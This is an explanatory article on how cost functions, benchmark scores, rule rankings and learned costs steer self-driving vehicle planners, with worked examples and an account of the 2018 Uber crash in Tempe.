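# Cost functions that steer self-driving planners: comfort, visibility and dangerous stalls

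## How a planner turns a cost function into driving

The planner is the part of a self-driving vehicle's software that decides, many times a second, where the vehicle should be and how fast it should travel, usually over the next few seconds. It relies on perception, which turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a model of the scene, and on prediction, which estimates where other road users will go. Its output is a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point.

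A self-driving car can nearly always take more than one trajectory. Behind a double-parked van, for example, it can wait, edge out or swing round. Many planners use a formula called a cost function to give each candidate trajectory a number, its cost, and then choose the one with the lowest cost. Engineers who want gentler braking or more room for cyclists can change this formula instead of writing an instruction for every street. Each change affects driving everywhere, which also makes the formula hard to check, because one that produces good driving at a thousand junctions may still leave the car stopped in the middle of another.

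### The planning cycle

Aurora, an American company that runs driverless trucks between cities in Texas and the south-west, calls its planner design "Proposer-Ranker" (Bagnell, 2024, *AI Alignment*). One part of the software proposes ways of driving and another ranks them.

Suppose a truck is in the right-hand lane of an interstate and a car is coming down the ramp beside it. The sensors pick up the car's position and speed, and the software places both vehicles on a map of the lanes. The proposer then generates a broad set of trajectories, such as holding speed, easing off, braking harder or moving one lane to the left. It leaves out anything the truck could not do with its steering, throttle and brakes; Bagnell compares this to considering only grammatical answers to a question in English. The planner also needs a forecast of the car's movement, since easing off helps only if the car is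 going to merge in front. The ranker uses that forecast to score every trajectory, and the truck starts to follow the best one. A moment later, new sensor data arrive and the procedure runs again.

The truck therefore never drives most of each trajectory it chooses. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual formal version, called receding-horizon planning. The planner outputs positions and headings for a fixed number of future steps, the horizon *H*. A controller converts them into driving commands and applies only the first, and then the system plans again. This lets the truck drop a plan as soon as the car on the ramp brakes. It also means that the driving an onlooker sees is the sum of hundreds of small choices, and nobody designed it as a whole.

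Aurora's ranking stage also enforces what Bagnell calls invariants, properties that must hold throughout the drive: the truck does not leave the roadway, and it does not avoid one anticipated collision by causing another. A cost only makes a candidate less attractive, but violating an invariant rules it out. Bagnell's reason for writing invariants by hand is that learning from data is weakest in very rare scenes, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way up the interstate, where even expert drivers may have no experience to demonstrate. Some planners go further and rank their rules in strict order of priority.

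Aurora's later documents keep this two-part design and suggest that more of it is now learned. In Aurora's patent application *Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2025), the proposer and the ranker are both learned models with a common underlying architecture, and the proposer produces forecasts for other traffic together with the candidate trajectories. Aurora has also advertised for an engineer to build onboard planning models with imitation learning (copying demonstrations) and reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward). A patent Aurora obtained in May 2026, by Urtasun, Lin and colleagues (2026), covers a learned planner that generates possible trajectories with "a unified cost function", though the application dates from 2023.

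Patents and job advertisements are weak evidence of what runs in a truck. Aurora's reports to investors describe the product more directly but in less detail. Its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes a new vision architecture and automated map-making, and doesn't mention a redesign of the planner. In July 2026 Aurora (2026) presented "Aurora Driver 2" as a combination of new software, second-generation hardware and a new truck. The 2024 account is probably still broadly right, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the ranking a person could read and edit.

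### Terms, weights and the sum

A cost function usually has several parts. Each part, or term, measures one thing about a trajectory: the expected delay, the risk of collision, or the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes and which passengers feel as a jolt. Each term has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. The total for a trajectory τ is

*J*(τ) = *w*₁*c*₁(τ) + *w*₂*c*₂(τ) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(τ) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(τ)

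where *c*ᵢ is a term and *w*ᵢ its weight. The planner takes the candidate with the smallest *J*. A reward function is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that higher is better; people who build planners tend to speak of costs, and people who train neural networks by trial and error tend to speak of rewards.

In an example of the sum with invented numbers, a car has come up behind the double-parked van and its planner is choosing between two candidates. The weights are 1 per second of delay, 1 per unit of jerk, and 1,000 for collision risk.

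| Candidate | Delay (s) | Jerk (units) | Collision risk | *J* with risk weight 1,000 | *J* with risk weight 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 6 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Pull out and pass | 1 | 2 | 0.002 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The car passes at the lower risk weight and waits at the higher one, with the switch at about 1,840. Below that figure, an engineer could raise the weight by hundreds without any visible effect in this scene. Only the ratios between weights matter, since doubling all of them doesn't change the candidates' ranking. A weight is in effect an exchange rate. At a risk weight of 1,000, the planner trades one extra second of delay for a reduction of one in a thousand in the chance of a collision, even if the engineer didn't intend that trade.

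The table is also limited to two candidates. If the best manoeuvre is to edge out half a metre to see past the van, but the proposer never generates that trajectory, no choice of weights will make the planner choose it.

### Where the objective acts

"Objective" here means any such cost, reward or score. The work needed to change an objective depends on where in the system it operates.

In the oldest arrangement, the vehicle computes the cost as it drives. *Systems and Methods for Costing Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvers* (Subramanian, 2022) describes such a planner. It generates multiple trajectories from sensor data and an initial path, then computes several costs for each, including a safety cost and a total cost. If the weights on these costs are explicit numbers, an engineer can edit one and the next planning cycle will use the new value. Testing the change takes far longer than making it,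 because the new value applies in every scene the vehicle encounters.

Computing a cost on the road does not guarantee that there is a number to edit. In *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2019), a neural network takes in lidar data and maps and produces a "cost volume", which assigns a cost to places around the car at successive future moments. A sampler supplies trajectories, and the planner picks the one that runs through the cheapest places. The procedure is still cost minimisation, but the costs come out of the network's millions of internal parameters, and engineers who dislike them have to train the network again. (Aurora's ranker also learns much of its scoring from recordings of expert human drivers.)

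Engineers can also use a reward only in training, before the car goes on the road. They train a policy, a rule that maps what the car observes to what it does, by letting it drive in simulation and rewarding or penalising the results. Rowe and colleagues train one with a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, comfort and so on. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, Σₜ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once training ends, the policy can run without the reward function. If engineers later decide that the comfort weight was too low, they have to retrain the policy and then measure what the new one does, because training only approximates the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

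Rowe and colleagues partly avoid this. At the start of each simulated episode, they draw random weights for every vehicle and feed them to the policy as an extra input. A single policy learns to drive cautiously under some weights and aggressively under others, so an engineer can adjust its style by changing the input. This works only for terms and ranges included in training, and adding a new term still means starting over. In their final system, this policy serves only as a teacher because it works from a list of objects and lanes. A second network, which works from camera images, learns to reproduce the teacher's trajectories. It never receives the reward directly, so changing the weights affects it only through the teacher.

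In the remaining arrangement, a trained network generates several trajectories and a score determines which one is used. Aurora's ranker does this scoring, and Motional, a robotaxi developer, describes a similar "Generator" and "Ranker". Engineers can edit the score without changing the network if it is an explicit weighted sum, but if it is learned, they must retrain the scorer, though possibly not the generator.

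Planners seem to drive better when they generate several trajectories and score them than when they output only one. Rowe and colleagues tested a single-output version and a scoring version of one planner, DrivoR, in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator in which the planner's actions change what happens next. When trained on human driving, the single-output version averaged 20.7 on the simulator's driving score and the scoring version averaged 35.7. With the researchers' own training method, the averages were closer, at 33.2 and 38.5, and on the most difficult scenes the single-output version did better, scoring 24.6 to the other's 21.6. The advantage in this test therefore depends on the training, and it reflects the wider choice of trajectories as well as the scoring.

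### How far ahead the sum runs

The planner sums each term in *J* over the planning horizon. Events after the last step don't affect *J* unless engineers add an estimate of the remaining cost, often called the cost-to-go. This cutoff hardly matters for keeping a lane or following a lorry, but it matters a great deal when a manoeuvre adds cost now and brings its benefit later.

Suppose a car is at a stop line and a parked van hides the road to the left. Engineers call the hidden region an occlusion. Rolling forward two metres would let the sensors see round the van, but it takes two seconds, adds a little jerk and brings the bumper closer to crossing traffic. If the planner scores only the next three seconds, it leaves out the benefit of a clear view, which is that the car can cross soon afterwards. Holding still therefore has the lower cost. When the planner runs again a moment later, the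 scene is unchanged and the result is the same. The car may keep waiting until the van drives off, even though nobody programmed it to wait indefinitely.

Lengthening the horizon solves only part of this. A single fixed trajectory that rolls forward and then crosses will cross whatever the sensors find, so its cost includes the chance of hitting a hidden car. To value the look itself, the planner has to compare plans that branch: roll forward, then cross if the road is clear and stop if it is not. With *p* for the probability that the road is clear, the expected cost of looking is

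*J*(look) = *c*(roll) + *p* · *c*(cross) + (1 − *p*) · *c*(wait)

Suppose rolling forward costs 1, crossing a clear road costs 3, waiting costs 10, and *p*, the chance that the road is clear, is 0.8. Looking first then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.4, compared with 10 for waiting from the start. The fixed trajectory costs 4 plus a fifth of the collision cost, which is far more than 10 with any sensible collision weight. Branching plans take much more computation than single ones. Adding a visibility term takes less, and it favours trajectories that reveal more of the relevant hidden road, so the planner can count the benefit of looking within a short horizon.

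A policy trained on rewards is less prone to this problem, because its training can account for what happens long after each action. At ten steps a second and with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward ten seconds away still counts for about 37 per cent of its value. The policy can therefore learn to roll forward and look, even if each trajectory it outputs is short, as long as its training included enough junctions with blocked views.

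The term "planning horizon" can also refer to sensor range. In slides from May 2026, Aurora (2026) credits its long-range lidar with "more than 34 seconds of planning horizon", or about a kilometre at highway speed. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, described the same 34 seconds in July as reaction time. The figure measures how early the truck can detect something on an open road, not how many seconds of each trajectory the ranker scores. A longer lidar range also doesn't let the truck see past a van parked at the corner.

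### From written costs to end-to-end networks

Rowe and colleagues report "a decisive shift towards end-to-end models", which go directly from sensor data to a plan, and say the dominant way to train them is to copy human drivers. A network trained only by copying learns to match recordings of human driving, so nobody writes down a driving cost for it. Tesla's driver-assistance system is the best-known commercial example. Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission for European approval, describes a neural network that imitates good human driving, with a trajectory "based on a continuous probabilistic optimization", and argues that this makes the system incompatible with rules-based regulation. The quoted phrase does not specify what quantity the optimisation improves, or whether anyone could adjust it term by term.

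Other companies have moved towards learning without giving up explicit requirements. Aurora, which competes with companies selling "end-to-end" systems, doubted in a June 2024 post that any of those systems would prove to be end-to-end in practice. Several designs that developers have described since then support that view. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, trains its perception, prediction and planning modules together and surrounds them with deterministic, rule-based guardrails. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that produces the robotaxi's trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo uses rewards and penalties in the simulator, where it trains the driving model by reinforcement learning.

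Explicit objectives have thus survived mainly in training rewards, in rankers and in the checks around a network, while the weighted sum that a vehicle minimises on the road has become less common. Waymo also describes a way to change behaviour without adjusting any weights. Software called the Critic searches driving logs for poor decisions, Waymo generates better alternatives, and these become training data. An engineer there who dislikes where the cars stop may find it easier to supply a few thousand examples of better stops than to work out which weight was wrong.

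## Trading comfort against safety

Comfort and safety usually require the same driving. A car that detects a red light early can brake gently, which is better for both its passengers and the driver behind. The two conflict when the software is uncertain. A shape at the roadside may be a child or a plastic bag, and braking hard could save a child but would jolt the passengers needlessly for a bag. In Berk's *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (2024), a Wall Street Journal article, Shai Shalev-Shwartz of the driving-software company Mobileye says nearly all the moral questions about autonomous vehicles come from a similar tradeoff, between safety and speed. He says changing the parameters can make a car too reckless or too cautious. To set such parameters for comfort, engineers need a number for discomfort, a number for danger and a rule for combining them.

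### How planners measure comfort

Passengers feel acceleration rather than speed. Longitudinal acceleration, in metres per second squared (m/s²), presses them into the seat or throws them against the belt. Lateral acceleration pushes them sideways in a bend, and equals *v*²/*r*, the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend. A car that takes a bend with a 25-metre radius at 10 m/s (22 mph) has a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², and slowing to 7 m/s roughly halves that. Motional, which built the nuPlan benchmark to score planners in simulation, links high acceleration in turns to car sickness. Jerk, in m/s³, is how quickly acceleration changes. Braking that builds to 3 m/s² over one second has a jerk of 3 m/s³, and braking that builds to the same level in a quarter of a second has a jerk of 12 m/s³.

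A planner has to reduce the discomfort of a whole trajectory to one number. One method sums the squared jerk at each moment, which makes a single violent jolt count for more than a longer, milder one. One second at a jerk of 6 then costs 36 and two seconds at 3 cost 18, although both bring the car to the same deceleration. Gu, Dolan and Lee, in *Runtime-Bounded Tunable Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, instead use the maximum lateral and maximum longitudinal acceleration, which don't measure how often the car lurches. nuPlan checks whether acceleration, jerk and similar quantities stay within fixed thresholds, so a planner that barely exceeds one loses as much as a planner that slams on the brakes.

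Limits on acceleration and jerk vary with their purpose. Gu and colleagues' planner samples accelerations between −4 and 3 m/s². An experiment at the self-driving company nuTonomy, described in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), capped braking at 3.5 m/s². Uber's test cars in 2018 treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Police found that the car in that crash could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that road. This last figure is a physical limit, while engineers chose the others. None of the chosen limits marks the point at which passengers become uncomfortable,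 which also depends on whether they are reading, dozing or holding a coffee. *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (Elsner, 2018) examines how a cost function might express passengers' perception of comfort.

Replanning can make a ride uncomfortable even when every plan is smooth, because the car may jerk each time the planner switches to a different one. NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planners on recorded scenes, now includes two checks for this. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), "History Comfort" adds 1.5 seconds of the human driver's past motion to the start of the new plan before testing it, and "Extended Comfort" compares the plans from successive moments.

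### How collision risk enters the sum

*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues, 2023) follows industry standards in defining risk as the probability of harm, which depends on how likely an event is and how severe it would be. The simplest version multiplies likelihood by severity. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring severity by the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 40 mph carries 16 times the energy of one at 10 mph. On this measure, a 0.1 per cent chance of the faster impact is worse than a 1 per cent chance of the slower one.

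Good probabilities are hard to get, so many planners use simpler measures. One is distance. Gu and colleagues score each trajectory by how close it comes to any stationary or moving object. Another is time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 30 metres behind a lorry and gaining on it at 10 m/s has three seconds. nuPlan's time-to-collision test is pass or fail, with a threshold of 0.95 seconds. Both measures miss some risks. A car three metres behind a lorry at the same motorway speed has an infinite time to collision because the gap isn't closing, yet it could not stop in time if the lorry braked. Distance catches that case but rates passing a metre from a parked car the same as passing a metre from a wobbling cyclist.

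Van der Ploeg and colleagues build a "risk field", a map whose values rise near anything the car should avoid. Each kind of object or road feature can have its own pattern of risk, so engineers can give a pedestrian a wider margin than a kerb. The planner minimises a cost that combines risk and progress. If every trajectory leads to a collision, their risk values still differ, so the planner can choose the least bad one.

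### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose that a car's sensors report an object ahead that may not exist. The cost function charges 10,000 for a collision and 20 for hard braking, and braking prevents the collision if the object is real. Let *p* be the probability that it is real. Braking costs 20 in either case, while driving on has an expected cost of 10,000*p*. The car should brake when

10,000 × *p* > 20, that is, when *p* > 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

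If an engineer multiplies the comfort weight by ten, the cost of hard braking rises to 200 and the braking threshold rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent. For objects right at the threshold, the car then brakes for 49 phantoms per real object instead of 499. The ride improves because the car no longer brakes for objects whose probability of being real is between 0.2 and 2 per cent.

The harm is much harder to notice than the improvement. If the car no longer brakes for objects with a 1 per cent chance of being real, an engineer who tries the new weight on 20 of them has about a four in five chance of meeting no real one and seeing only smoother driving. The threshold is an indifference point, the probability at which braking and driving on have the same expected cost. It is easier to judge than the weights because a person can say whether 2 per cent is acceptable without knowing what 200 units of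 discomfort feel like.

The formula also assumes that *p* is accurate. If objects that the software rates at 0.1 per cent turn out to be real 1 per cent of the time, the car drives on when the true probability is five times the intended threshold, even though the weights haven't changed.

Real braking is less effective than in the example and carries some danger. If it removes only half the expected harm, the threshold doubles to 0.4 per cent. If it removes all the harm but creates a one in 1,000 chance of a rear-end collision with a cost of 10,000, the cost of braking rises from 20 to 30 and the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. David Margines, a product director at Waymo, told Berk that Waymo's software allows for this danger, because braking or swerving for small animals such as chipmunks and birds can itself be dangerous. Reluctance to brake hard is therefore partly a safety matter,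 which is obscured when a cost function counts all of it as comfort.

A planner can also keep driving for a moment and take another reading. This often shows whether the object is real, but a car at 44 mph covers about 20 metres in a second, and a collision that braking could have prevented may become unavoidable during the wait. Uber's engineers fixed the length of such a wait in advance.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

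On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, for most of those 5.6 seconds it predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

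Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 43 mph. It then began what the company called "action suppression". It held back braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber told the NTSB it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

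After the second had passed, the car would brake up to the limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually, because the design did not allow full braking merely to make an impact less severe. In Tempe the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been streaming video on her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

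The jerk limit mattered as well. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained when the system recognised the emergency. Braking that built up at that rate for the whole time would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off too, for a different reason. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brake module could not prioritize commands from the two systems. Early reports did not clearly distinguish the two decisions. KQED, a public broadcaster, quoted the Board's preliminary account, in which Uber said it had not enabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives fear of false alarms as the reason only for Uber's own suppression period. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its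 own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The Board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The Board accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

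The design decisions that the Board described were a timer, two limits and a rule against braking only to soften an impact. None was a weight in a sum, though the crash is often described as a case of comfort outweighing safety. The timer ran for a full second however likely the collision was, so it had no threshold of 0.2 or 2 per cent to adjust, and the rule assigned no value to a slower impact. A lower comfort weight would not have helped earlier either, because the software was not yet predicting a collision to weigh against comfort.

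Uber changed most of these choices before it resumed testing in December 2018. It removed action suppression, allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also kept the Volvo system active. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which left fewer chances for false alarms.

### Hard constraints

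Engineers can forbid collisions with a hard constraint instead of penalising them in the cost function. The constraint rules out trajectories, as Aurora's invariants do, and the cost function ranks only the rest. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier planner that works this way. Its cost function adds up terms for distance from the lane centre, speed error, acceleration, jerk and yaw rate (how fast the car rotates), but freedom from collision is a separate condition, so smoothness can never compensate for a predicted collision.

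This protection fails when no trajectory meets the condition. If a rule requires one metre of clearance and a cyclist swerves to within 80 centimetres of the car, every candidate trajectory already violates it. The planner then has no permitted option, so engineers have to write a fallback. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, replaces its best trajectory with an emergency stop if it predicts a collision on that trajectory within two seconds.

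A constraint can also stop the car permanently. Van der Ploeg and colleagues discuss a planner that bars the car from anywhere a hidden pedestrian could reach. It guarantees that a permitted plan always exists, but not that the car will make progress. On a street with many blocked views, the constraints can leave the car with no way forward.

A constraint on collisions still requires a decision about how much safety to trade for comfort. Every trajectory in traffic has some chance of collision, so "no collision" has to mean something like "a probability below one in a million". Choosing that figure is the same kind of judgement as choosing a weight, except that the planner then, oddly, ignores risk just below the limit and rejects risk just above it. It also matters which quantity is constrained. Uber's engineers made the limits on braking and jerk hard constraints, which put smooth braking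 above preventing the collision.

### Scores with multiplied penalties

The main planning benchmarks use a form between a sum and a constraint. *Driving on Registers* (2026) gives its general structure. The score for a trajectory τ is a product of penalties multiplied by a weighted average of qualities:

score(τ) = ∏ⱼ *p*ⱼ(τ) × Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ

Each penalty *p*ⱼ is 1 if the car keeps a rule and 0 if the car breaks it, though a few rules allow ½. If any penalty is 0, the whole score is 0. The qualities *b*ᵢ, such as comfort and progress, also range from 0 to 1, and a planner can trade one for another.

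nuPlan's closed-loop score, for a planner whose actions change what happens next, is

NC · DAC · DDC · MP · (5EP + 5TTC + 4SC + 2C) / 16

The four multipliers stand for no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and making progress at all. The average contains progress relative to the human driver (EP), time to collision (TTC), speed-limit compliance (SC) and comfort (C).

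NAVSIM's first version kept only the collision and drivable-area multipliers, and averaged progress, time to collision and comfort with weights of 5, 5 and 2. FlowR2A gives the formula for the current version, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16

Here TLC is traffic-light compliance, LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC are History Comfort and Extended Comfort. Comfort now makes up a quarter of the average, up from a sixth. Failing one comfort check lowers the average as much as losing 40 per cent of the available progress, because each removes two of the 16 points.

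The formula gives the following scores to some simple cases, each of them perfect except for the fault named.

| Case | EPDMS |
|---|---|
| No faults | 1.00 |
| Fails both comfort checks | 0.75 |
| Stands still in its lane when it could have driven on | 0.69 |
| Receives one half-penalty | 0.50 |
| Fails both comfort checks and time to collision | 0.44 |
| Has an at-fault collision that scores zero | 0.00 |
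| Swerves 6 metres or more along the oncoming lane to avoid that collision | 0.00 |

Multiplication works as intended in the first two rows and the sixth, where no gain in comfort can make up for a collision that scores zero. A penalty of ½ is weaker because better scores elsewhere can offset it. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists ½ as a possible value for both collisions and driving direction. At that value, a trajectory with one such fault and a perfect ride scores higher than one that breaks no rule but is rough and leaves little safety margin.

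The last two rows show the method's main weakness, which is that it cannot rank plans that all score zero. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), the direction score falls to zero once the car has travelled six metres in an oncoming lane within one second, except at intersections. A car at 22 mph covers that distance in about 0.6 seconds. A plan that crosses the line to avoid killing someone can then score the same as one that stays in lane and hits them. A filter in NAVSIM reduces this problem by cancelling a penalty if the human driver in the recording scored zero on the same rule. This removes the penalty for a necessary swerve if the human also swerved, but it can also remove the penalty for a planner that broke the rule for no good reason.

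A car that stands still scores 0.69 because it avoids collisions and uncomfortable movements. nuPlan prevents this with an extra multiplier for making progress, which NAVSIM's formula lacks. CaRL, a reinforcement learning method for training planners, also multiplies its reward by penalties, so such gaps can affect how a car learns to drive as well as how a benchmark ranks it.

Published scores also need careful interpretation. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports EPDMS both with and without a correction to the human filter. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which introduced the current benchmark, discourages researchers from quoting the score without its second stage, in which planners face synthetic variations of each scene. CodeWAM's results on the older test set use a single stage. PDM-Closed led the official leaderboard in March 2026 with 56.6 out of 100, but it chooses trajectories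 using a formula closely related to the one that scores it. Its lead is therefore weaker evidence of good driving than a lead on an unrelated test would be.

### Rules in order of priority

Censi and colleagues' "rulebook" distinguishes a swerve from a collision by ranking rules in order of priority instead of weighting them. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the violation could be the time the car spends above 45, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. When a rule against collisions ranks above a rule against crossing a double line, the car crosses the line to avoid an obstacle.

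Rulebooks also avoid a problem with hard constraints, which can leave the planner with no permitted option. They rank outcomes by how badly they violate the rules and forbid none outright, so the planner can always look for the least bad one. The rules don't all have to be ranked against each other. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule can outrank another, or the two can be equivalent or incomparable. Engineers can leave the order unspecified where they don't care which of two manoeuvres the car chooses.

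Where designers care which rule takes priority, they can rank the rules instead of tuning weights. Censi and colleagues had a car overtake a stationary vehicle under two rulebooks. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. When the order was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed close by. Both rulebooks ranked getting past the vehicle above these two rules, so waiting behind it was the worst option.

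The serious weakness of a strict ranking is that it gives up any amount of a lower-ranked good for the smallest gain in a higher one. Suppose a gentle stop has a collision risk of 0.00100 per cent and an emergency stop a risk of 0.00099 per cent. A planner that follows a strict ranking chooses the emergency stop. At the exchange rates in the braking example, the gain in safety is worth 0.001, while the hard braking carries a penalty of 20, which is 20,000 times as large. Since two trajectories almost never have exactly equal risk, the comfort rule would hardly ever affect the choice.

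Another experiment by Censi and colleagues shows the same effect with more at stake than comfort. They simulated a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two oncoming vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, and limited its braking so that it had to hit one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority, it stayed in its lane despite the faster impact, because the vehicle there was on the wrong side of the road. The planner followed the ranking its designers had specified, which put avoiding blame above reducing harm.

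Engineers can soften a strict ranking of rules by treating small differences as ties. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule is max(0, *C*₀ − *l*), where *l* is the distance to the obstacle and *C*₀ is the distance that counts as enough. Every trajectory that leaves at least *C*₀ scores zero, and lower-ranked rules decide between them. Gu and colleagues divide each measure's values into "buckets" and treat values in the same bucket as equal. They rank distance to stationary objects first, then distance to moving ones, then lateral and longitudinal acceleration, and last how closely the car follows its reference path. A larger bucket makes a measure matter less. In simulation, the car passed close to parked vehicles and slowed late for a pedestrian under some settings, and kept its distance and slowed early under others.

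However, two nearly identical trajectories can fall into different buckets. Gu and colleagues also reject any trajectory that exceeds an absolute limit, such as the one on lateral acceleration, however well it does on distance. If every candidate exceeds some limit, the strict ranking has no acceptable action to return, and the planner needs a fallback, as it does with hard constraints.

Ranking every pair of rules becomes impractical as their number grows. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Their illustrative hierarchy puts human safety at the top and comfort and progress at the bottom. They consider the order below human safety open to discussion, and argue that, after public debate, regulators should settle the priorities that affect safety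 and liability. Their method lets engineers combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum. For a lane change near a junction, Censi and colleagues added two penalties, one for changing lane too late and one for turning, with the turning penalty multiplied by a constant. The path depended on the constant they chose.

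## Learning a cost function from human driving

Engineers who tune weights by hand have to decide how many seconds of delay a smoother ride is worth. Few people could answer that about their own driving, but they make this trade-off whenever they brake for a merging lorry or hang back behind a cyclist. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of such choices to infer a cost or reward function that would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that earns it. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) adopts the inverse method because driving has "many hard-to-specify nuances" and people act differently in the same situation.

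### The maximum-entropy model

A driver who brakes early for a queue on Monday may brake late for it on Tuesday, so no cost function can make every recorded trajectory the cheapest one available. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treated human choices as a matter of probability. Applied to trajectories, their model makes the probability that a person drives τ fall exponentially with its cost:

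*P*(τ) = exp(−*J*(τ)) / Σ exp(−*J*(τ′))

The sum runs over all the available trajectories τ′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of cost divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.7. Of the many distributions that could reproduce the average behaviour in a set of recordings, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages. An early application was to infer route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis.

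The overall size of the weights matters here, unlike in a planner that picks the lowest-cost candidate. Doubling all the weights concentrates more of the probability on the lowest-cost trajectories, so larger learned weights describe more consistent drivers.

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) applies the model to NGSIM, a set of vehicle tracks from American highways. For each recorded scene, the software generates a limited number of candidate trajectories that start from the human driver's position and speed and keep or change lane at various speeds. It forecasts how the surrounding vehicles would respond to each candidate, including any braking it would force on them. It then measures each candidate's features (the field's name for the terms *c*ᵢ) and computes the candidates' probabilities under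 the current weights. Finally, it adjusts the weights to make the trajectory the human drove more probable, and repeats the process.

When the cost is a weighted sum, the adjustment is

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ + η (*c̄*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ(human))

where *c̄*ᵢ is the average value of feature *i* that the current cost predicts, with each candidate counted according to its probability, and η is a small step size. If the current cost predicts more jerk than the human produced, the weight on jerk rises. If it predicts less, the weight falls.

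Suppose a car is closing on a slower lorry and has three candidate plans. The human driver braked at once. The gap feature counts one unit for every 5 metres the gap is below 30 metres. The weights start at 1 for jerk and 0.5 for the gap, and the step size is 0.2.

| Candidate | Jerk | Gap shortfall | Cost before | Probability before | Cost after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
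| Brake at once | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 23% | 1.54 | 42% |
| Ease off | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 38% | 1.58 | 41% |
| Hold speed | 0 | 3 | 1.50 | 38% | 2.42 | 17% |

Before the update, the predicted average jerk is 0.85 and the predicted average shortfall is 1.53. The human's jerk was 2 and the shortfall was 0. The jerk weight becomes 1 + 0.2 × (0.85 − 2) = 0.77, and the gap weight becomes 0.5 + 0.2 × (1.53 − 0) = 0.81. In this example, one update is enough to give the human's choice the lowest cost.

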